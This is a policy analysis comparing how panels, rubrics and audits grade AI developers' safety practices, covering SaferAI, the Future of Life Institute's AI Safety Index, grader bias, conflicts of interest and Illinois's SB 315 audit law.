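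The index's team replied that releasing model weights earns points on six indicators. EleutherAI checked the scores and found that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret, had received five of those six points. They also disagreed about BLOOM-Z, an open research model that lost points on seven questions about user data. The team said it would award points to any developer who disclosed that it didn't store or sell such data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might accuse them of.

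EleutherAI was not a neutral critic, since the people who wrote its post had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. The index had given the model 53%, and they rescored it at 85%. Some of their corrections were factual. For example, the index had marked BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned the computers that trained it, although its paper does report this. Others depend on judgment, such as whether an open model's license can stand in for a company's terms of service.

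The charge is weaker against a transparency index than against a safety rating, because a transparency index is supposed to measure what companies publish. A company that reveals how much computing power it used has become more transparent, whatever its motive. EleutherAI's better point is that the index gave equal credit to facts that let outsiders check a model and to text that they learn very little from.

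The team has since changed the index twice. In 2024 it asked companies to submit their own reports, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some disclosures were substantial, such as the computing power used in training, while others clarified that a company didn't use human labor to create its training data.

For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators. Twelve now cover how a company acquired its training data, including the top five sources for each method. Another five cover the data's properties, including whether outsiders can access or replicate it. Wan and colleagues say they drew on recent research, changes in the industry and lessons from the original indicators. The new items partly address EleutherAI's complaint about data. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

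The index also now gives an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the item on web crawlers (programs that collect pages for training data) comes with a short sample answer that names two crawlers and links to opt-out instructions. A company could copy the form of that answer in minutes, but an item that requires a specific, checkable fact is hard to satisfy with empty prose. The company would have to name a real crawler, and website owners could check the name against their own records.

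The pay-to-win charge was half right. Companies that prepare their own reports and engage more with the team score considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend heavily on effort. But the biggest companies haven't benefited, though EleutherAI expected them to. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs came top in 2025, and Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google, Meta or Amazon, which finished in the middle. All three leaders sell mainly to businesses, which probably ask for this kind of documentation.

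### How to raise a score without becoming safer

SaferAI publishes its weights, so readers can calculate how much a company could raise its score through writing alone. Cohere, for example, scored no more than 10% for justifying the risks it leaves out, a criterion that makes up 5% of the total. If it hired someone to write a careful, well-referenced argument for leaving out the same risks, and that argument earned full marks, its total would rise from 8% to about 12.5% without the company testing for any new dangers.

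That gain of 4.5 points is more than the maximum of 3.25 points a company can earn for promising to halt development when its safeguards fall short. SaferAI has a reason to reward justifications, since a company that has to defend an exclusion may discover that it can't. Even so, a company looking for easy points would justify its exclusions before it promised to halt development.

An even easier way to raise a score is to change "may" to "will". Google DeepMind scored 50% for a list of safeguards that it "may include", and a firmer verb would probably have raised the score without any change in the safeguards. The firmer wording has consequences for the company only if someone will enforce it, and California's fines could make a false commitment expensive.

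Companies can also write their safety frameworks to fit the rubric. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, third of the twelve companies and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to the process of writing G42's framework. SaferAI's help may have improved the framework or only made it match SaferAI's criteria more closely, and nobody can tell which from the score.

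A rise of this kind can be legitimate. When a company that already tests its models every three months commits to that schedule in its framework, it doesn't immediately become safer, but its employees and regulators can now hold it to the commitment. However, a company with no intention of testing could publish the same commitment and get the same points.

### Items that are harder to game

The most direct remedy is to ask for evidence that the company did what it promised. A designer could split one of SaferAI's subjects into two items:

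1. The company commits to publishing its safety evaluations for new models.
2. It published them for every major model that it released in the past year.

In a year that included Grok 4's release, xAI would pass the first and fail the second. The risk assessment domain of the AI Safety Index has a similar aim, since the Future of Life Institute tells panelists to focus on the assessments companies have carried out. Because a company could still publish the results of weak tests, the institute also looks at how hard testers tried to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and whether independent experts reviewed the work.

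Outcome items go further by counting what happened. A company can't remove a jury verdict or a wrongful-death lawsuit from the record by writing better documents. But outcome items can't count the worst outcomes that frameworks address, such as a biological attack, because they haven't happened. A company with a billion users will also have more reported incidents than one with a thousand, even if its products are safer per user. Safety benchmark results don't depend on the number of users, but developers can tune their models to a public test, and panelists said that passing the current ones demonstrates only "basic functionality".

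SaferAI gives lower scores for discretionary wording, so a company can't get full credit for writing "as appropriate". This penalty can backfire if scorers look only at the wording, because a company that honestly writes "may" and then installs the safeguard will score lower than one that writes "will" and never installs it. The penalty works much better when the rubric also includes an item that checks whether the company followed through.

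Rubrics also need a rule for items that don't apply. The White House study counted inapplicable watermarking items as passes, while the 2023 transparency index counted many inapplicable questions as failures unless the developer said they didn't apply. Leaving such items out avoids both errors. A company that passes 10 of the 30 White House items, two of them only because it makes no audio or images, scores 33%. Without those two items, it scores 8 out of 28, or 29%.

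None of these designs replaces an outsider who can look inside the company. Stelling and colleagues say that without independent audits, nobody can tell a careful company with thin documentation from a careless one with good documentation. Their rubric gives credit for promising to hire auditors, and a stricter item would require the auditor's published findings. Such findings may become easier to get, since a new Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute.

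### Do panels see through paperwork?

Some panelists clearly tried to tell real safety practice from good paperwork. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute reports that they got credit only for signing general safety commitments, except that two of them got slightly higher grades for having safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Reviewers found useful thresholds in xAI's framework, but judged them "effectively non-binding" because the company has not defined who has the authority to act when a model crosses one. They also contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive with Google's record on policy, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative".

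OpenAI disclosed in the institute's survey that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", a detail that no framework would have contained. Testing this late is a weakness because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it, and the institute recommends that OpenAI assess those risks earlier. But OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. If graders penalized such candor, other companies would learn to leave the question blank. In this case, OpenAI still came first for risk assessment.

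The panel's treatment of promises to pause is less reassuring. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop developing a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to the institute, the February 2026 version only commits the company to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pledges.

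Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind got a lower grade for its safety framework than in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, falling from C+ to C. OpenAI stayed at C+, Meta rose from D+ to C-, and Anthropic rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers praised Anthropic's new framework for its detailed definitions, thresholds and threat modeling, and this detail seems to have outweighed the loss of perhaps its most important promise. This fits critics' complaint that rubrics give higher grades to longer documents that commit companies to less.

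There are more charitable explanations. The panel's membership changed between the two editions, a one-step rise in the grade may reflect a tiny change in the score, and Anthropic's new policy adds outside reviews of its risk reports, which could matter a lot. But the grades don't support a general claim that experts aren't swayed by good writing.

Panels also can't verify most of what they read. The institute says it can't check individual company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Survey answers have the same weakness, because companies write those too.

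A panel's main advantage over SaferAI's scorers is its wider range of evidence, but a rubric could use the same evidence. If SaferAI added an item on whether a company had kept its promises to pause, every scorer would have to mark Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta down on it, whereas a panelist can notice the broken promise and still decide that other things matter more.

### Two graders with the same indicators

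The closest comparison between a panel and a rubric is in the safety frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index. SaferAI supplied its evidence as well as the indicators, so the panel and the rubric differ mainly in method rather than evidence.

The next table covers the five companies that both have graded. It also includes scores from Zach Stein-Perlman's website, AI Lab Watch (2025), as of 13 July 2025.

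| Company | SaferAI | Panel, December 2025 | Panel, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | 3% |
| Rank correlation with SaferAI | | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two graders put the companies in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. To calculate it for n companies without ties, take the difference d between each company's two ranks:

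rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places between the SaferAI ranking and the July panel's. Each moves by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

A correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence when it covers only five companies. Two random orderings would match at least this well about once in 24 tries. The graders also already knew something about the companies. Anyone who knew only that Anthropic and OpenAI belonged in the top two places and xAI in the last could have guessed the rest and been sure of a correlation of at least 0.8. Adding more companies wouldn't necessarily help. If SaferAI gave zeros to the four companies that have no framework, the correlation over all nine would be 0.95, but the increase would mainly show that both graders can tell whether a document exists.

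The dates matter as well. SaferAI scored Anthropic's old policy, so the December panel is the better match, and its correlation is only 0.58. That figure is rough, because three companies tie at C+ and two at D+. Still, the agreement is weaker where the documents match better. Google DeepMind was three steps ahead of Meta in December and only one step ahead in July, so later changes to the frameworks can't explain why the panel and SaferAI rank the two differently. (The Future of Life Institute mentions that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and those scores would be the fair comparison for the July panel.)

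AI Lab Watch disagrees with SaferAI much more about Meta. In AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores, Google DeepMind led Meta by about 16 points. Nearly half of the lead came from risk assessment, which covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind scored 29% in that category and Meta scored 1%. Research accounted for about a quarter of the lead.

Research also supplied most of Meta's low score, and without it the total would have been below 1%. Microsoft's scores are similarly far apart, at 18% from SaferAI and 3% from AI Lab Watch. Both companies have written reasonable frameworks by the industry's low standards, but Stein-Perlman found almost no sign that either was doing the kind of testing he wanted. His standards are demanding (even Anthropic got only 27%), so the low scores don't prove that the frameworks are empty, but they suggest that SaferAI's scores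 aren't a reliable guide to what Meta and Microsoft actually do.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Financial researchers have a useful way to sort out disagreements like these. Investors buy ratings of how companies treat the environment, their workers and society, and agencies often rate the same company very differently. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these agencies and found that the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54.

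They sorted the agencies' indicators into a common list of categories and split the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share | Example from grading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters assess the same subject differently | 56% | Giving the same whistleblowing policy a B or a D |
| Scope | Raters cover different subjects | 38% | Counting safety research or ignoring it |
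| Weights | Raters disagree about how much each subject matters | 6% | Counting governance as a quarter of the total or a tenth |

Weights account for a surprisingly small share of the disagreement, given how often critics of ratings focus on them. This suggests that agreeing on weights would leave most of the disagreement between two graders unresolved. The percentages may not carry over to AI developers, because Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon studied a mature industry that rates hundreds of companies.

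Most of the disagreement between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch about Meta probably comes from scope. SaferAI is judging a document and AI Lab Watch a broad range of practices, so neither is wrong about Meta.

Stelling and colleagues also use scope to explain why the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind above Meta. That fits the overall grades but not the frameworks domain, where the panel used SaferAI's own indicators. The remaining explanations are measurement and weights, and weights alone could explain the order of the two companies in July 2026. Google DeepMind scored 27% for risk treatment and Meta 20%, while Meta led on the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%. A panelist who cared most about safeguards could therefore accept all of SaferAI's dimension scores and still rank Google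 DeepMind higher.

The December grades are harder to explain this way. The panel gave Google DeepMind the same letter as OpenAI and put it three steps above Meta. In SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind trails OpenAI by at least 7 points on every dimension and never leads Meta by more than 7, so no weighting of the four dimensions would place it closer to OpenAI than to Meta. Panelists probably read Google DeepMind's framework more generously than SaferAI's scorer did, or gave the company credit for research that the framework doesn't mention, though they might instead have weighted the items within a dimension very differently.

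## Limiting the effect of graders' opinions of particular companies

The panel may have read Google DeepMind's framework generously because its members already thought well of the company. That could be bias or sound judgment, depending on what their opinion was based on and which items it affected.

### Bias, severity and knowledge

A biased grader scores a particular company lower or higher than she would score another company with the same evidence, whereas a severe grader scores all companies low. A panelist who has fallen out with OpenAI is therefore a bigger problem for the ranking than one who is pessimistic about the whole industry.

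Bias is hard to tell apart from knowledge. Suppose a panelist remembers that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. She should use that fact when she judges whether xAI keeps its promises, and a panel exists partly to bring in this kind of knowledge. But she would be biased if she also let it lower xAI's mark for whether its framework names an executive responsible for risk, because the missing model card has no bearing on that question.

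A useful test is whether the same fact would have lowered another company's grade as much. This is hard to judge for military work, where the panel criticized only Anthropic. Panelists had a specific reason, a reported link between the company's technology and a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. The Future of Life Institute also reports that xAI is committed to military uses "without ideological constraints", but doesn't describe any panelist weighing that. The panel could not have lowered xAI's grade for it, because xAI got an F in the domain anyway.

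### The halo effect

The halo effect is the influence of a grader's overall impression on her marks for separate items. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the problem in 1920 after studying how US Army officers rated their subordinates. The ratings for different qualities were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. In one group, ratings for physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with ratings for intelligence and 0.39 with ratings for leadership.

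Graders don't notice when their opinion of a company affects their grades. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating, though all three were the same in both films. The students denied that how much they liked him had affected these ratings.

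A later experiment more closely resembles grading a company on several domains. In 2013 John Malouff and colleagues asked 159 university teachers to grade the same piece of written work. Some had first graded a good oral presentation by the same student, some a poor one and some none. The written work got the highest marks from teachers who had graded the good presentation and the lowest from those who had graded the poor one.

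If a halo effect influenced the AI Safety Index, a company's grades in different domains would be more alike than its practices in them. Converted to numbers, the July 2026 letter grades for the five domains other than current harms have an average correlation of 0.92 with one another. The average correlation between current harms and those five is 0.72. A halo effect would produce this pattern, because four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmark results, which leave less room for a grader's general impression of the company.

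Scores in different areas could also be correlated for reasons other than graders' opinions of a company. A company with a serious safety team probably does better at testing, governance and disclosure, and a company that publishes nothing does badly on all three. This explanation applies somewhat less to a model's benchmark scores. SaferAI's four dimensions have a lower average correlation, about 0.6, but all twelve companies it rates have published a framework, so they differ less from one another.

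Agencies that rate companies for investors show clearer signs of a halo. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found what they called a rater effect, in which an agency that liked a company overall tended to score it higher on individual categories. They suggested this may happen because agencies assign analysts to companies rather than to categories. They also noted that some agencies make it impossible to score well on an item without answering their questionnaire, which would lower a company's scores across categories if it didn't respond. This would produce the same pattern even if analysts had no opinion of the company.

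### Experiments with and without names

The best evidence on reputation comes from peer review, where an editor can show some reviewers the authors' names and hide them from others.

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran such a trial at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference. Each of about 500 papers went to four reviewers, two who could see the authors and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favorable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. For a paper with an even chance, odds of 2.10 mean a 68% chance. (Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh later argued that the statistical test used in the trial can find bias where there is none, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

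Jürgen Huber and colleagues found a larger effect in 2022 using a single finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher. They showed each of 534 reviewers one author's name or neither. Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

In a 2016 medical trial, Kanu Okike and colleagues sent 119 reviewers an invented manuscript with deliberate errors. Of the reviewers who could see that the supposed authors were prestigious, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who couldn't. The first group also rated the methods higher, but was no better or worse at finding the errors.

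It can be reasonable to trust a Nobel laureate's paper more, since a reviewer can't check everything and a good record is some evidence of good work. A safety grader might similarly reason that a vague sentence from a careful company probably describes a careful practice. That may be right, but it gives the company credit twice if another item already covers its record. Huber's experiment also found a penalty for little-known authors, which is a concern when grading Z.ai or Mistral, because panelists in North America and Europe probably know much less about Z.ai than about OpenAI.

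In one respect, reputation probably influences safety panelists less than it influences these reviewers. Panelists see evidence on every company side by side, while a reviewer reads a single paper and has little but the name to go on where the paper's evidence is incomplete. But panelists have followed some of these companies for years, so they may already have opinions of them.

### Why a larger panel doesn't cure a shared opinion

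How much a shared opinion limits a panel depends on how closely the graders' errors match. Let s be the typical size of one grader's error about a company, r the correlation between two graders' errors and n the number of graders. The sum of their errors has a variance of ns², plus rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of graders. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

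Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. The next table gives the typical error of a panel's average when each grader is typically off by 0.6 grade points, about two steps on the letter scale.

| Graders | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

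If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, seven graders do about as well as two independent ones, and adding 13 more hardly helps. Using seven graders whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 would help much more.

A shared opinion is also hard to detect from the grades. Graders who are wrong in the same direction agree with one another, so the visible spread of their grades falls from 0.6 to 0.42 when r is 0.5. The usual estimate of the error of the average, 0.42 divided by the square root of seven, is 0.16, but the true error is 0.45. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a wrong result for the same reason.

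Nobody knows r for the AI Safety Index. Panelists read the same grading sheets, so a mistake in a sheet reaches all of them, and they presumably read much of the same news. Some also share a workplace or a cause. For example, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj are both core academic members of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. These links are a reason not to treat the seven graders' opinions as independent, though they don't show that the graders' errors match.

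### The panel's possible conflicts

For its first edition, the Future of Life Institute recruited mainly from academia to reduce conflicts of interest, and its experts volunteered. This rules out employees of the graded companies, but one member of that panel, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, had been a visiting researcher at Google. Robert Trager, a member of the 2026 panel, advises "industry leaders", according to his biography, which doesn't name them. The biographies list jobs and awards but don't cover research funding or investments.

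Other panelists have taken public positions against what the companies are doing. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that opposes the race to build superintelligence. Views like these apply to most of the nine companies, so they should mainly affect how harshly the panelists grade overall. Encode has also opposed OpenAI in particular. In December 2024 it sought to file a court brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit, and OpenAI subpoenaed Encode the following year. Readers would want to know whether Revanur graded OpenAI's governance.

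The institute also has ties to companies it grades. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025), and he led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Musk, who founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Neither man grades companies. Anthropic came first but xAI failed, so the grades don't consistently follow these ties. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also put Anthropic first, so favoritism by the institute is a less likely explanation for its rank, though people in the same small field may share a good opinion of the company.

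A more concrete problem is that the Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they support its own campaign, through an indicator on the superintelligence statement. The index describes the statement there as an open letter with a broad coalition behind it, and doesn't mention that the institute organised it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) identifies the institute as the organiser, and the institute's newsletter called it "our Statement on Superintelligence". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the panelist Stuart Russell among the signatories.

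This indicator has a small effect on a company's overall score. If panelists weight the ten information-sharing indicators equally, an A instead of an F on this one adds 0.07. Z.ai is the only company whose chief executive signed the statement, and it is one of the five that answered the institute's survey, which is another of the ten indicators. Alibaba Cloud did neither and finished 0.01 behind Z.ai. Panelists may have ignored the statement, but the order of those two companies could easily depend on their cooperation with the institute.

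The survey indicator is easy to defend, because the answers give the public information it wouldn't otherwise have. The statement is some evidence of a company's attitude to risk, but a company could oppose a ban for reasons unrelated to carelessness. The institute could drop the indicator or at least state its own role on the grading sheet.

The institute also advocates for AI legislation. Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026) describes an advertising campaign on AI with a budget of up to $8 million. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, calling for "an FDA for AI" while discussing the December 2025 grades. One of the index's indicators covers how companies engage with safety legislation, so a company that lobbies against the kind of rules the institute wants may lose marks for it, though many people would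 think it should.

There is no public evidence that any of these ties or views biased a grade. Companies would have a motive to produce such evidence, but their public replies mostly dispute what the graders measured. Mistral said the index doesn't suit its approach, which it could have described in the survey. NDTV quotes Tegmark as saying that the institute contacted the company "many, many times" and got no response. Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that reports by the institute and SaferAI didn't take all its safety work into account. When Reuters asked xAI about its grade that December, the company sent "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automated reply.

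### How opinions get into a rubric

Written criteria seem to reduce bias. In an experiment published in 2020, David Quinn had 1,549 teachers assess a second-grader's writing sample, which mentioned a brother whose name suggested either a Black or a white family. On a vague scale of whether the writing was at grade level, teachers rated the apparently Black child 4.7 percentage points lower. Quinn found no such gap when teachers used a rubric with defined criteria. The experiment tested racial bias rather than the effect of a company's reputation, but its comparison of a vague scale with defined criteria is still relevant to grading companies.

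Bias can still enter before the scoring starts. A designer who favors a company can include criteria that suit it, such as criteria on research, or weight its strengths heavily. Fixing the criteria in advance prevents this only if the designer doesn't yet know how the companies will score. SaferAI rated companies in 2024 and later narrowed its evidence to frameworks, so its researchers could have guessed which companies would gain. Stelling and colleagues give sensible reasons for the change, and add that many of the criteria match practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. A designer could also use such a survey to set the weights.

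Ambiguous text is the third way a grader's opinion of a company can affect its score. A grader who trusts the company may read "we will assess risks regularly" as a commitment to a schedule, while one who doesn't may read it as an evasion, and both could defend their scores.

G42 is the obvious company to check for all three, because SaferAI helped write its framework and then ranked it third. The disclosure is a single sentence in two footnotes, and it leaves out what the help consisted of and whether G42 paid for it. But readers can still test how much bias it would take to produce that ranking.

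G42's rank depends on governance, where it scored 38%. It averages about 20% on the other three dimensions, while Meta and Google DeepMind both average about 23%. The weights alone would explain G42's lead over Meta only if a neutral designer would have given governance less than about 14% of the total instead of 25%. Generous scoring of governance alone would explain it only if G42's score there were inflated by 12 points. Both are possible, but a single generous reading by a grader would not be enough to produce either.

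SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so scoring it meant partly marking its own work. It should have asked an outsider to score G42, or left the company out of the ranking. For the same reason, US securities rules forbid credit rating agencies from rating a borrower they have advised on its corporate structure.

### Hiding the names

The peer review trials suggest removing the companies' names. This is feasible for safety frameworks because SaferAI already extracts the passages that bear on each criterion. A colleague could delete company and product names from these passages, shuffle them and give them to a second scorer.

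Graders would often recognise the company despite the disguise. In Rebecca Blank's experiment at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, referees identified the author of nearly half the papers they received without names. There are only a dozen safety frameworks, and anyone qualified to grade them has probably read several. Short extracts would be harder to recognise than whole documents, and a grader from nuclear or aviation safety might not recognise them.

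Hiding company names hardly works when graders assess incidents and governance. A grader who reads about a chatbot that produced sexualised images of real people, or a nonprofit foundation that controls a public benefit corporation, knows which company she is grading. Removing enough detail to prevent that would also remove the information she needs to grade the company.

A panel could instead hide the companies' names until graders have scored anonymous extracts from the frameworks and submitted those scores. Graders would then see the names and the rest of the evidence, and could change any score if they wrote down why. Itiel Dror and other forensic scientists recommend a similar sequence for examiners who compare fingerprints or DNA. This method lets graders use what they know about each company's record, and the changes show how much that knowledge, or the name itself, affected the scores.

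### Changing the order of grading

Graders are less likely to let their overall opinion of a company affect its scores if they grade all companies on one indicator before moving to the next, because they can compare each company with the eight others they have just read about. In 2016 Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found that people who assessed job candidates side by side chose based on past performance, while people who assessed them one at a time relied more on gender stereotypes.

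The institute's grading sheets already present the evidence by indicator, but panelists may still rely on a general impression of a company when they turn that evidence into a single letter for the whole domain. Asking for a mark on each indicator would fix this, but a panelist who graded current harms and safety frameworks would have to give 117 marks instead of 18.

An easier change would be to shuffle the order of the companies. The sheets on information sharing list Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third under every indicator, which matches their ranking in the previous edition. A panelist who reads Anthropic's long entry first each time may start to judge the others against it.

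### Declared interests and mixed panels

Publishing each panelist's funding, investments, paid advice and campaigning would take little effort, but the benefit may be limited. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005 that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more distorted advice than those who didn't disclose theirs, and that the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

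It is safer for a panelist to skip a company she has ties to. But if she is unusually strict or lenient, her absence will move that company's average even if nobody is biased. The staff can correct for this by estimating how strict each panelist is from the companies that everyone graded.

Mixed panels reduce the effect of shared opinions, which declarations don't address. In the table above, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the error of a seven-person panel from 0.45 to 0.34. The institute could look for people who know the field but disagree with the current panel, such as safety engineers from other industries, insurers, or researchers who think existential risk gets too much attention. Former employees of AI companies would also bring a different view, but they would have grudges, friendships and sometimes shares in those companies. A panel drawn only from academia has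 fewer financial conflicts but probably more opinions in common.

### Removing each grader in turn

The last remedy needs no new graders, because the staff just recalculate the results leaving out one panelist at a time. Suppose five panelists grade three invented companies, and grades round down as in the AI Safety Index. The last three columns show each company's average without the panelist in that row.

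| Panelist | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Alder without her | Birch without her | Cedar without her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B- (2.7) | B (3.0) | C- (1.7) | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| 2 | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) | C- (1.7) | 2.43 | 2.08 | 1.43 |
| 3 | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) | 2.53 | 2.18 | 1.53 |
| 4 | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | D (1.0) | 2.60 | 2.25 | 1.60 |
| 5 | B- (2.7) | D (1.0) | C- (1.7) | 2.43 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
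| All five | 2.48 | 2.20 | 1.48 | | | |

With all five panelists included, Alder gets a C+ and Birch a C. Removing panelist 4, a strict grader, raises all three companies' scores but doesn't change their letter grades or ranking. Removing panelist 5 raises Birch to a C+ and puts it ahead of Alder. She gave Birch 1.5 points less than the other four did on average, but she isn't a strict grader, since she gave Alder and Cedar slightly more than they did.

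This doesn't prove that she is biased. She may have noticed that Birch's testing report contradicts its press release, in which case she is the only one who graded Birch correctly. The staff should ask for her reasons, show the other four any evidence they missed and let them regrade. If she has no reasons, the institute could publish both results and say that the order of Alder and Birch depends on one grader.

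The check can't detect an opinion that the whole panel shares. If all five graders disliked Birch equally, removing any one of them would barely change the result. Only graders who don't share the opinion, or don't know which company they are grading, could expose it.

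## Choosing a method or combining the two

Hiding names, recruiting more graders and writing out reasons all take time, and how much time is worthwhile depends on how readers will use the grade. People use grades to inform the public, to tell a company what to fix, to track change between editions and to support legal or contractual decisions.

### Matching the method to the purpose

A panel suits the general public fairly well, because its members can consider lawsuits, survey answers and broken promises together, and most readers want a short verdict. Readers should be wary of ranks, though. Axios reported in July 2026 that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. But in the Future of Life Institute's December scores, the companies in fourth to seventh place all scored between 1.02 and 1.17, and xAI was only 0.07 ahead of Meta. xAI's later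 fall of 0.52 is worth reporting, but its fourth place in December meant very little. The institute could sort companies into three or four bands and rank them only where the gap is larger than the panel's typical error.

A company that wants to improve needs scores on separate items. SaferAI's rubric is better for this because it has a weight and a suggested improvement for each criterion. The Future of Life Institute also gives each company recommendations, and some are specific, such as telling OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group. But Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received the same three recommendations almost word for word, and no company can tell how much a particular fix would raise its grade from the Institute.

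A rubric is also better for tracking change, as long as its items and scorers stay the same. A panel can track change too if the staff add a few of last year's company files, unaltered, to the new ones. If the new panel grades the old files 0.3 points lower than the old panel did, then about 0.3 points of any fall in this year's scores probably comes from stricter grading. Grading the old files takes each panelist a few extra hours.

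Legal and contractual decisions need criteria that the AI developer knows in advance. If a hospital's contract had required OpenAI to keep a C+ in the AI Safety Index, OpenAI would have breached it in July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03. A better contract would name the practices the hospital cares about, such as publishing safety test results for every new model, and say who will check them.

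### What an Illinois auditor will check

SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to assess its compliance with the Act and its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

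The Act seems to set duties for the auditor to check but no grading scale. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists seven things that an audit report must contain:

1. Whether the company has substantially complied with the Act.
2. Any material deviations, with explanations and recommendations.
3. A detailed assessment of the company's internal controls.
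4. The people who carried out the audit.
5. Their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them.
6. The method and the kind of information reviewed.
7. The lead auditor's signature.

The list includes no letter grades, percentages or weights. The result will resemble a single yes-or-no item with a list of exceptions, and two auditors could still disagree about which deviations are "material".

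Many of the duties also depend on a safety framework that the developer writes itself. The developer must publish the framework, cover certain subjects in it, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and protection of model weights, and then follow it. An auditor can therefore find that a developer followed its framework without finding that its thresholds are strict enough, which gives developers a reason to promise less. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley reads the law more broadly and expects audits to cover whether safeguards work. The seven required contents fit the narrower reading better, but nobody will know how auditors interpret the law until they start work.

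A rubric can fill part of this gap. SaferAI's scorers, for example, mark down vague promises, even though they can't tell whether a company kept them. A reader learns much more from the rubric score and the audit report together than from either one alone.

The audit has a narrower scope than the AI Safety Index. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots in the institute's evidence fall outside that definition.

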